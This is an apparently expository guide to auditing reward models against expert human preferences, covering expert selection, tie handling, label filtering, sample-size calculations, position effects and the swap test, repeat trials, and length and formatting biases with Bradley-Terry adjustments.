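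The test should also match the planned use. According to *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge with about 20 possible scores tied the top answer of four with at least one other 99% of the time. Such scores may separate good answers from bad ones without helping to choose the best.

### Choosing the experts

An expert's credentials are easy to check but may not cover the question. A tax lawyer, for example, may know little more about patents than a layperson. For this reason, Hwang and colleagues had experts select questions close to their field and, in another round, write questions on topics they knew intimately. Few audits can match every task to a specialist, but auditors can at least ask experts how well they know each topic and record the answer with the verdict.

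Letting experts skip tasks avoids uninformed verdicts, but it can leave an easier sample. In a check of citations, Hwang and colleagues let 15 researchers skip claims outside their expertise, but told them to avoid skipping where possible because it would bias the sample toward simple claims and short citation lists. An auditor can also pass each skipped task to another expert and report how many tasks nobody took.

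The experts should not be people who labeled the reward model's training data, because the model may have learned their personal tastes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore splits its data by person, so that nobody's choices are in both the training and the test set. New people from the same company may still be too similar if the company has trained them all in the same habits. The instructions matter too. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from Nvidia, annotators who compared code had to consider whether it contained enough comments. If an audit repeats that instruction, it will account for part of the agreement between the experts and a reward model trained on the data.

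Experts also shouldn't know which system wrote an output, or what score the reward model gave it. Removing names may not be enough, because some systems have a recognizable layout. Hwang and colleagues converted all reports to one format, but they suspect this is partly why the experts tended to rank reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the automatic score did. Leaving Elicit out raised agreement between the score and the experts from 51.6% to 58.9%. The auditor should therefore check that a reformatted output is still as readable as the original.

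### What the experts may answer

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators graded each pair on a six-point scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second much better), with no zero, or marked that neither answer was valid. They also gave a short reason for their choice.

The dataset has 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 language models, and over 6,400 people took part. Those who judged science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed work experience in software, and those who judged other languages had to be fluent in them. They could search the web but not use a language model. The instructions excluded requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset is of little use in several fields where an expert audit would be most valuable.

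The reason for leaving out ties goes back to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, takes the opposite view that forcing a choice between similar outputs adds noise. Both effects are likely, since a forced choice can reveal a weak preference but also records a random guess in the same way as a strong preference.

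Allowing ties creates another difficulty because people use them differently. Among the experts who compared images for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some never declared a tie and one did so in 25.7% of cases. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, so some of the ties probably hid real differences. AI judges can also overuse ties, although this is not evidence about experts. One judge in *GenArena* (2026) declared a tie in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a clear winner.

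Asking how much better one side is lets researchers separate firm verdicts from weak ones. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged some of their pairs again three days later. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with a sample this small it could be due to chance.

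Experts do not all interpret the steps in the same way, however. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, verdicts on general tasks, science and code cluster around "better" on either side, while verdicts on tasks in languages other than English cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies that supplied the annotators may have trained them differently, or that the tasks in other languages may have been easier. An auditor should therefore be careful about averaging grades across experts.

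An expert who answers "neither is valid" has judged whether the outputs are acceptable, not which is better. If two legal memos both miss the controlling statute, one may still be clearly better, and the reward model will still score them. It would make sense to have experts always choose one output, then rate the difference as large, small or negligible, and then mark any output they would not accept. The auditor then has a verdict for every pair and can count how often experts preferred an output they considered unusable.

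### What filtering does to agreement

Wang and colleagues removed every pair from *HelpSteer3-Preference* that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. They then kept the three closest grades for each remaining pair, as they had for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and dropped the pair if those grades were more than two steps apart. They published the pairs whose average grade rounded to zero but did not train their reward models on them.

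Suppose five annotators score a pair −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3. The procedure keeps only 2, 2 and 3 and records the pair as a clear win for the second answer, although two of the five clearly preferred the first.

The filtered labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference* have a high weighted kappa of 0.890, probably in large part because of the filtering. Keeping the three closest grades and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, which is nearly all of the total rise.

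The filtered figure is hard to interpret because keeping only the most similar choices can produce agreement by chance. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two outputs without reading them, at least three must get the same result, so keeping the three most similar choices always gives perfect agreement. A six-step scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

Filtering is reasonable for training data, where a doubtful label can do harm, but it is less suitable for an audit because the outliers may be right. For example, only one of five physicians might notice a dangerous dose. Disagreement can also be systematic. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human labels on the same input often form separate clusters, especially for subjective qualities. The surgeons and family physicians described earlier would form two such clusters, and discarding the smaller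 one would hide a real difference between specialties.

It also makes the reward model look better, because the remaining pairs are easier. The automatic score that Hwang and colleagues tested matched the experts on 51.6% of all pairs, but on 62.4% of those where the experts agreed with each other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the new reward model predicted 72.8% of preferences correctly among the 291 pairs with a "much better" verdict, fewer than half of the 673 in which people preferred one side. Auditors can report such figures, but they should also report the figure for all pairs and the number of verdicts each step removed.

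### How many verdicts are enough

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether experts prefer one system to another. If they have no preference, the win rate is 50%. The number of independent verdicts needed to tell a true rate p from 50% is

n = [z₁ × 0.5 + z₂ × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding one that does. For p = 0.6,

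n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)² / 0.1² ≈ 194

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a slightly simpler formula, (z₁ + z₂)² / (4(p − 0.5)²), which gives about 196 judgments, or about 263 with the 90% power that Lee prefers. The same calculation applies to testing whether a reward model matches experts more often than chance.

These numbers assume that every verdict is independent, but an expert who likes concise answers will like them in many pairs. If each expert gives m verdicts and any two verdicts from the same expert have a correlation of ρ, the total has to grow to

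N = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 20 verdicts per expert and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and N is about 378, which takes 19 experts.

| True win rate | Independent verdicts | Verdicts at 20 per expert, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,526 |
| 60% | 194 | 378 |
| 65% | 85 | 165 |
| 70% | 47 | 91 |

At an average win rate of 60%, a correlation of 0.05 means that the experts' personal win rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which is quite plausible. The correlation can also be much higher. If the gap between the surgeons and the family physicians in *CLR-voyance* (85.6% against 48.0%) came entirely from who was judging and not from the different cases, the correlation would be about 0.16, and an audit with 20 verdicts per expert would need about 780 verdicts.

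Adding experts helps more than collecting more verdicts from each one. If one expert's verdicts have a correlation of 0.05, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than 1/0.05 = 20 independent verdicts, so five experts can never provide the equivalent of 194. If each expert gives 10 verdicts instead of 20, the required total falls from 378 to about 281, but the auditor has to find 29 experts. Verdicts on the same pair are also correlated, so a fixed budget usually goes further on new pairs than on repeated ones. The exception is a subset of pairs that several experts judge so that the auditor can measure their agreement.

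Lee found almost no effect of correlation in data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models. But Lee tested for correlation between verdicts on the same prompt, and prompts rarely repeat on the site, so the result doesn't show that twenty verdicts from one physician are independent.

The formula also excludes ties, which made up 18% of the verdicts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. At that rate, the auditor would need about 237 independent verdicts to get 194 usable ones, or about 461 with the clustering above.

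Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 verdicts to estimate the win rate before deciding on the full number. In one example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that the full study needs about 731 verdicts for 90% power. But the 95% confidence interval of such a pilot runs from roughly 42% to 70%, so the number needed could be anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands. It is probably safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and to use the pilot to estimate the rate of ties and the correlation between verdicts from the same expert.

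Choosing tasks cleverly can save only a limited number of verdicts. Lee proves that if the difference between two systems is spread over many kinds of task, no allocation of verdicts does substantially better than one proportional to how common each kind is. A curated set of tasks on which the systems differ more consistently needs fewer verdicts, but it covers less of what users ask. An auditor who can collect only 50 independent verdicts can reliably detect a win rate of about 70%, and should report a result near 50% as inconclusive rather than as evidence that the systems are equally good.

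## Order of presentation and repeated judgments

Collecting more verdicts reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't help if experts tend to favor the output on the left or the one they read last. A position effect is a change in the verdict caused by an output's place on the screen or in the reading order. It could arise because the first output sets the standard for the second, because the last one is fresher in memory, or because an expert who has just read ten pages reads the next ten less carefully. These influences can favor opposite positions, so it is hard to predict which position has the advantage.

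### Position effects in people

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people made up differences between the stockings, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. An auditor therefore can't rule out a position effect by asking the experts about it.

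*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people preferred the middle of a row of similar things, such as pens, chairs or pictures, rather than the right side. Identical items are also an extreme case, because people have only position to base their choice on.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent position effects. In a 2009 experiment by Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues, people tasted several samples of the same wine without knowing they were identical, and tended to prefer the first. Those who knew a lot about wine also favored the last sample when there were four or five. In 1996, the economists Renato Flôres and Victor Ginsburgh found that finalists in the Queen Elisabeth music competition in Brussels, who play in random order, were less likely to be ranked near the top if they played on the first day. But tasters and jurors judge one thing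 at a time and can't go back, whereas an expert comparing two outputs on a screen can reread either.

### A gap with two explanations

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the annotators' averaged choices favored the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second answer therefore won 53.3% of the tasks in which either answer was favored. Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have been more impressed by what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

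The second explanation could account for the whole gap. Suppose that position has no effect, that a stronger model beats a weaker one in 60% of pairs, and that the stronger model's answer comes second in two-thirds of the tasks. The second answer then wins

2/3 × 0.60 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 53.3%

Other details of the data don't show whether the gap comes from order or quality. Most of it comes from slight preferences, which favored the second answer in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. A weak bias toward the second answer would produce this pattern in close pairs, but so might a small difference in quality. The second answer also scored higher on helpfulness, which was rated separately, in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for the first. But the order could have influenced these ratings too, because the annotators gave them in the same session, with the same two answers in front of them.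 Randomizing the order of each pair would have removed the ambiguity.

### Experts judging AI outputs

Few studies have measured position effects among experts who judge AI outputs. One of the larger datasets comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025), a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and choose between answers from two randomly selected models. The researchers preferred answer A 9,107 times and answer B 9,392 times, so B won 50.8% of the votes for either answer. If the site also randomizes which model's answer is labeled A, the average position effect among these researchers is probably below two percentage points.

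In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators saw up to four translations side by side, nearly all by AI systems, and scored each from 0 to 100. The scores also varied very little with a translation's position on the screen, although a small position effect might matter more when experts must choose one translation than when they score each one.

Software developers are an exception. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users of a coding tool that shows two AI-written completions, one above the other. The users chose the top one 86% of the time. The tool randomizes the order, so this can't be because stronger models appeared on top more often. But users accept the top completion with Tab and the bottom one with Shift and Tab together, so the effect of position is confounded with that of an easier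 keystroke. Users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 to choose the bottom one, from which Chi and colleagues infer that choosing the top one was not automatic. Still, six seconds may be just enough to read the top completion, find it acceptable and hardly look at the other. In an audit, both choices should take the same effort.

In *PRIMEAPE*, a set of comparisons in seven languages, annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of untied judgments on four of five criteria (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the opposite direction from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The annotators were experienced, but the tasks needed no specialist knowledge. Unless the sides were assigned at random, this preference has the same two explanations.

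Position effects are much better documented for AI judges than for experts, because running a model twice is easy. *Ideation Arena* (2026), in which domain experts compare research ideas, also gave 500 comparisons to each of 11 AI judges in both orders. Ten of the judges kept between 70.6% and 92.5% of their choices when the order changed, while GPT-4o kept only 45.0%. These figures are weak evidence about experts, so an auditor has to measure the effect in the audit itself.

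### The swap test

The auditor can do this by showing each pair in both orders, with half of the experts seeing output A first and the other half seeing B first. Suppose A wins 64% of comparisons when it comes first and 52% when it comes second. Then

order-balanced win rate = (64% + 52%) / 2 = 58%

position effect = (64% − 52%) / 2 = 6 percentage points

An auditor who had always shown A first would have reported 64%. The same calculation works for other features the auditor can vary, such as length.

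The 58% is A's win rate without any position effect only if coming first helps A as much as coming second hurts it. The two percentages aren't enough to test this. Coming first might add 4 points and coming second take away 8, which could happen if A is long and suffers when a tired expert reads it second. A would then win 60% if position didn't matter, though 58% would still be the correct average over the two orders.

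Detecting an effect of this size takes a fairly large sample. In the example, the output shown first wins 56% of the time, since A wins 64% when it is first and B wins 48% when B is first. By the formula in the previous section, telling 56% from 50% takes about 540 independent verdicts. A smaller audit should still balance the order, but failing to find a position effect in 100 verdicts is only weak evidence that there is none.

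Symmetry in percentage points also breaks down when the effect is strong, because a win rate can't go above 100%. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem if the auditor adds a term c for the advantage of coming first:

P(A wins when first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + c)))

P(A wins when second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b − c)))

For the example, this gives a − b = 0.33 and c = 0.25, and A would win 58.1% without the effect, almost the same as the simple average. In *Copilot Arena*, c would be about 1.8, which is large enough to move every balanced win rate noticeably toward 50%. Chi and colleagues' ranking does not include this term, and it puts the best and worst of ten models only 0.22 apart, implying that the best would beat the worst about 55% of the time. If every user favored the top position equally strongly, the figure without that effect would be about 61%. The order of the models may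 well be right, but the differences between them are probably larger than the ranking suggests.

Before fitting a model of clinicians' preferences, Elhassan and colleagues added a mirrored copy of every comparison, with the two answers exchanged and the result reversed. This makes the analysis treat both sides alike, but it can't replace a swap test because it can't show what a clinician would have chosen if the answers had been presented the other way round.

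### Why balancing does not remove the noise

Balancing the order makes the average fair, but each verdict still comes from one particular order. An expert who always picks the first output gives every output a 50% win rate when the order is balanced, which looks the same as having no preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) discusses this problem in language models that chose between texts. Across 27 runs, the models decided between 8% and 84% of items by position, with a median of 40%.

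A judge can also have no average position effect and still change its verdicts when the order is swapped. Mikhailov and colleagues gave 12 AI judges the same pairs in both orders. One of them, Qwen3-32B, favored the first and second positions about equally overall but kept only 68.1% of its verdicts after the swap. Similarly, if some experts on a panel favor the left position and others the right, position could decide many of their verdicts even though the panel's average effect is close to zero, as it is in *SciArena*.

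This noise lowers the maximum agreement a reward model can reach with the experts. Suppose position alone decides 20% of the experts' verdicts, and the experts choose the better output in the rest. With balanced order, the better output wins half of that 20% by chance, so a perfect reward model would match 80% + 10% = 90% of the verdicts.

Most reward models have no position effect of their own because they score each output separately, as Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. Length or formatting can sway the experts and the reward model in the same direction, but position can raise agreement only if the order is related to the model's scores. Randomizing the order prevents this. In the swap example, if A has the higher score and the auditor always shows the higher-scoring output first, agreement on this pair is 64% instead of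 58%.

### Repeat trials

To test how stable an expert's verdicts are, the auditor can show the same pair again days or weeks later, with the order reversed and the first verdict hidden. An expert with a firm preference will pick the same output both times, while one who chooses by position will pick the other output the second time.

For example, suppose an expert judges 40 pairs twice, with the order swapped the second time. The expert picks the same output both times in 28 pairs (70%), the first-shown output both times in 9, and the second-shown output both times in 3. If the 12 changes were random, about 6 would favor each position, so the 9 to 3 split suggests a pull toward the output shown first. But chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so the auditor should combine the repeats of several experts before drawing a conclusion.

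The delay matters because an expert who remembers the first verdict may repeat it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. No rating changed by more than one point. Preferences can be much less stable. In the three-day repeats from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases overall.

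If a person picks their usual favorite with probability r, two verdicts on the same pair agree with probability

s = r² + (1 − r)²

With s = 0.68, r is 0.80. A reward model that always picked these users' favorites would therefore match only about 80% of their individual verdicts.

Repeats also help to explain disagreement between experts. Suppose two lawyers agree on 60% of pairs. If each also agrees with their own earlier verdicts only 60% of the time, instability is enough to explain the disagreement. If each is 95% consistent, they must have different favorites on many pairs. Let d be the share of pairs on which they do. If both are equally consistent, they agree with probability s when they share a favorite and 1 − s when they don't, so

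agreement between them = (1 − d)s + d(1 − s)

For the consistent lawyers, d is 0.35 / 0.90, or about 39%.

Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds of data for 100 questions in each of four fields. The original expert judged the answers again at least two weeks later, and a second expert with a similar background also judged them. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

| Field | Same expert agrees on repeat | Two experts agree | Implied share of pairs with different favorites |
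|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 94% | 82% | 14% |
| Healthcare | 91% | 87% | 5% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 96% | 78% | 20% |
| Engineering | 93% | 82% | 13% |

Researchers in the humanities and social sciences were the most consistent with themselves and agreed least with each other, so most of their disagreement appears to be about what makes a good answer. The differences between fields could be partly due to chance, and the last column is approximate because the formula ignores ties. Zhao and colleagues don't mention reversing the order for the repeats. If the order stayed the same, an expert who always favored one side would look perfectly consistent, and the 94% average self-agreement would be too high.

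The translators in the study by Zouhar and colleagues were less stable. When they saw three translations at a time, a translator's two scores for the same translation differed by an average of 10.5 points out of 100, while scores from two different translators differed by 17.0. The disagreement between translators seems to come from both instability and lasting differences between people.

Taking the majority of several verdicts helps when experts change their verdicts on the same pair. If each expert is consistent but they disagree with one another, the auditor should report the reward model's agreement with each group of experts separately.

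## Length and formatting

Length and formatting are harder to isolate than presentation order, which an auditor can swap without changing the text of either output. A longer output usually contains more content, and headings or bold text can make an output easier to use. An expert who prefers the longer or neater output may therefore be judging it fairly or being swayed by its appearance.

### Why longer and neater outputs win

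A longer answer has room for the exceptions, deadlines and alternative readings that a client may need. Yang and colleagues point out that quality in law often depends on such edge cases and nuances, which take words to explain. A lawyer who picks the longer memo because it covers them is right. But length is easy to see, and a hurried expert may mistake it for thoroughness and pick a padded answer.

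Formatting works in a similar way. Bold text can lead a physician straight to the dose in a treatment plan. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people learn and reduced their mental effort. The cues probably also help people choose between two outputs, though that is a different task from learning. But they draw attention to a wrong dose just as effectively, and a table can make a thin answer look complete.

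Some preferences are plainly mistaken. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Overall, these judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

In other cases, the preferred length and formatting depend on the task. One clinician on *MedArena* praised an answer for its formatting, while another called an answer "a bit unwieldy" and wanted a brief one. Wu and colleagues report that detail accounted for 75% of the reasons clinicians gave on documentation tasks, while clarity and presentation accounted for 60% on tasks about communicating with patients. These percentages come from a small part of only 153 reasons, but it makes sense that a template for a medical record should be thorough and a letter to a patient easy to read.

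People often prefer longer answers, but the preference is usually moderate. In the seven-language comparisons by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and AI judges 64.9%. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests AI models on spoken dialogue, reports a length preference of 12.9% for people and 17.3% for AI judges. Speech has no headings or bold text, so formatting can't explain that preference.

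Before the audit starts, the auditor should decide whether readability counts as part of quality, and tell the experts. Otherwise some will reward a clear layout and others will try to ignore it.

### The length-inversion experiment

When the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared answers, their choices matched the intended order of quality well, but the better answer was nearly always longer. The typical excellent answer was 1.38 times as long as the good one and 1.99 times as long as the intermediate one. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed which answer was longer.

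1. They took pairs that the same lawyer had already judged and kept the excellent answer unchanged.
2. They set a target length for a new version of the weaker answer by doubling the length of the excellent answer and subtracting the length of the old weaker one. If the excellent answer has 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target is 3,000. The gap is still 1,000 words, but now the weaker answer is longer.
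3. They had the same language model write the weaker answer again with the same settings, plus an instruction to aim for the target length without mentioning it.
4. They accepted the first complete answer that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one. If an attempt missed, they adjusted the request in proportion. For example, if the model wrote 2,500 words when asked for 3,000, the next request was for 3,600.
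5. The lawyer then compared the excellent answer with the new one, in random order.

The lawyers gave 300 verdicts. The excellent answer had won 70.3% of these pairs in the original study, but it won only 43.7% with the lengths reversed, so the lawyers preferred the supposedly worse answer slightly more often than not. The drop, calculated from unrounded figures, is 26.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 41.1.

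Yang and colleagues divided the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q. If the inversion reverses L and leaves Q alone, then

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Adding and subtracting the two lines gives

L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

The excellent answer would therefore win 57.0% of comparisons if length favored neither side. About two-thirds of its original 20.3-point advantage over chance is associated with length.

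| Comparison | Verdicts | Win rate before | Win rate after | Length part (L) | Remainder (Q) | Balanced win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 15.8 | 8.6 | 58.6% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 9.6 | 4.6 | 54.6% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 13.3 | 7.0 | 57.0% |

These estimates are rough. The 95% interval is 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q, so the lawyers' preference for quality apart from length could be close to zero or about as large as the length part. The intervals account for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for the similarity of verdicts on the same task, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

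Like the swap test for position, the calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If being longer added 10 points and being shorter took away 16.6, the excellent answer would win 60.3% of the time without any influence of length.

A more serious problem is that the experiment changed the content along with the length. An intermediate answer that was half as long as the excellent one had to triple in length. The model may have filled the space with repetition, or it may have covered provisions that the first version left out. In the second case, the new answer was better, and a lawyer who switched to it was not biased. L therefore combines any bias toward length with the value of any useful content the model added. If the forced length made the new answer rambling, some lawyers may also have rejected it for that reason, and L would understate how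 much length helps in ordinary pairs.

In the original verdicts, the higher-level answer's win rate did not rise steadily with the gap in length, although it should have if lawyers simply rewarded extra words. The higher-level answer won 64.0% of comparisons in the quarter with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 words or more), with a peak of 70.7% in between. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer rather than how much longer it was. Very long answers may also have annoyed some of them, which would offset the benefit of additional content.

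The experiment would be more informative if the model also rewrote some weaker answers at their original length, which would show the effect of rewriting alone. Lawyers who did not give verdicts could also mark which added passages were useful and which were filler.

### Adding length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model

When an auditor can't create new outputs, the usual alternative is a statistical adjustment. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced one for Chatbot Arena and found that the ranking of AI models changed after controlling for length and formatting. The formula adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model for each feature:

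P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g₁ΔLength + g₂ΔHeaders + g₃ΔLists + g₄ΔBold)))

The terms a and b are the strengths of the AI systems that wrote the outputs. Each Δ is the difference between the two outputs in that feature, rescaled so that 1 means one standard deviation. Fitting the equation to the data gives the strengths and the weights g₁ to g₄ together. A positive weight means people tend to choose the output with more of the feature. Setting every Δ to zero gives the predicted result for two outputs that match in these features.

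Fitting the same formula to the inversion experiment, with a single length term that is +1 when the excellent answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, gives a strength difference of 0.30 and a length weight of 0.56. With the length term set to zero, the excellent answer would win 57.5% of the time, almost the same as the 57.0% from the simpler calculation.

Wu and colleagues applied the adjustment to the clinicians' choices on *MedArena*. They counted the characters, headers, list items and bold passages in each answer and noted whether it had citations. For each feature they counted, they divided the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts. An answer with four bold passages, compared with an answer that has one, gets (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6 before the rescaling.

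The answers clinicians preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. However, length was not significant in the joint model.

| Feature | Weight | 95% interval | Win rate if otherwise equal and one standard deviation ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 40% |
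| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |

Both results about length can be true. The formula gives each AI model its own strength, so if clinicians like a model that usually writes long answers, most of that preference is attributed to the model's strength rather than to length. Longer answers also tend to have more bold text, which the formula weights separately. Wu and colleagues conclude that length doesn't contribute meaningfully to perceived quality once the other factors are accounted for, but this is too strong a conclusion because the interval for length reaches 0.322, which would mean that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 58% of the time.

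The negative weight for lists is surprising, though one clinician did praise an answer for having more information "instead of just a list". The weight may also come partly from how Wu and colleagues counted lists. They describe a list item as a hyphen or asterisk followed by a space, and bold text as a double asterisk. A bold phrase usually ends with a double asterisk and a space, so if the program followed this description literally, it also counted much of the bold text as lists. In that case, the weights for lists and bold text are hard to interpret separately.

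### Stable rankings and single verdicts

The adjustment hardly changed the ranking on *MedArena*. The models' strengths with and without it correlated at 0.96, although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that style doesn't drive the ranking.

Even so, it says little about single verdicts, because the effects of style can cancel out across a system's many comparisons. Suppose two systems each write the longer output in half of their comparisons. Experts choose by length alone in 30% of the comparisons, and in the rest they prefer system A 60% of the time. Then A wins

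0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 57%

System A is still ahead, and adjusting for length would not change the order. But 30% of the verdicts depended on length alone, and an auditor who checks a reward model pair by pair uses these verdicts. A reward model that always scored the longer output higher would match all of that 30% and, if length is unrelated to quality, about half of the rest. It would agree with the experts on 65% of pairs without any ability to recognize quality.

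The correlation can also stay high when the ratings change considerably. For example, it is unaffected if every gap between systems shrinks by the same proportion. On *MedArena*, the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was near the bottom, fell from 257 rating points to 161 after the adjustment. Part of that change may be noise, since each rating is uncertain by about 50 points.

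Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed a much larger dataset of 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. After adjusting for formatting, the models' strengths had a correlation of 0.985 with the original ones, even higher than on *MedArena*. Yet one model, Mistral's mistral-large-2512, dropped from 3rd to 24th of 116.

### What the French votes add

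The voters on Compar:IA are members of the public, so their preferences can't stand in for those of physicians or lawyers. But there are enough votes to see how the adjustment behaves.

The estimated effect of each feature depends heavily on which other features the statistical model includes. When bold text was the only feature, a one-standard-deviation increase in it was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19.0% after headers, lists, emoji and code blocks were added, and to 11.0% in a larger model with length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Odds that are 11% higher mean a win rate of 52.6% between otherwise equal answers, a small effect. In the larger model, length was associated with 8.3% higher odds. Because longer answers usually have more headers, lists and bold text, the data can't show how much each contributes.

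Among short answers, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred, compared with 6.3% among long answers. This pattern is consistent with fair judgment, since an extra paragraph is more likely to add something essential to a short answer. It doesn't prove the judgments were fair, because a bias toward longer answers could also weaken when both answers are long.

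The larger model moved 36 of the 116 AI models by at least ten ranks. Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the rankings with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. If the adjustment mostly removes bias, the adjusted ranking should agree with these tests more closely than the original does. The rank correlation with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.72 for the original ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The ranking adjusted for formatting also had a lower correlation than the original on each of the other six tests. All of these differences could be due to chance, and the tests covered only 10 to 38 of the models. Still, there is no sign that the adjustment made the ranking more accurate, and it may have removed some real differences in quality along with the bias.

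Better AI models may write clearer and more complete answers, in which case subtracting the effect of formatting penalizes them for it. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side. Arena, the website that grew out of Chatbot Arena, acknowledged the same problem when it added an adjustment for positive tone, warning that tone and quality may be related in ways its data can't separate.

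### Programmers who prefer shorter explanations

Longer responses don't always win comparisons. Mittal and colleagues compared people's choices with those of 13 AI judges, including two reward models, in three kinds of programming work. People using AI tools in their own code editors, probably mostly working programmers, made the choices for code completions and edits. The choices for coding questions in a chat came from Chatbot Arena, which is open to anyone. None of these groups is a vetted panel of experts, but the people choosing completions and edits had to use the code they chose.

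The researchers had a language model note which of two outputs did better on each of several criteria, such as handling errors or explaining the code. They then fitted one regression to the people's choices and another to each AI judge's, and compared the weights. In the chat setting, AI judges preferred longer explanations of code and people preferred shorter ones. People also gave more weight than the judges did to whether a solution fit their particular problem. Long explanations may get in the way when a programmer just wants to paste in a function, a problem AI judges don't face because they never have to use the code.

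The exact weights are uncertain because each setting has only about 500 examples. A language model also decided which output met each criterion, so its preferences may have affected the results. Even so, an auditor should not apply a length adjustment from general chat data to code, where it may have the wrong sign.

The same caution applies within a panel of experts. The surgeons described earlier valued exhaustive answers and the family physicians did not, so a single weight for length could come out near zero for such a panel, although both groups care about length. *Skewed Score* (2025), which presents statistical models for checking automatic graders, gives each grader a separate weight for the difference in length. An auditor could do the same for each expert or, if there are too few verdicts, for each specialty.

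### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to compare only outputs of similar length. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand research papers, selected the three answers closest in length for each of 300 questions before asking people to compare them. This needs no statistical assumptions, but it changes what the audit measures. A system that usually writes long answers is judged mostly on its shorter ones, which may not be typical, and if its main strength is completeness, matching removes that advantage. Matching may also leave too few pairs, as it would in *JudgmentBench*, where the answers from different levels usually differed by hundreds of words. Outputs of equal length can also still differ in formatting.

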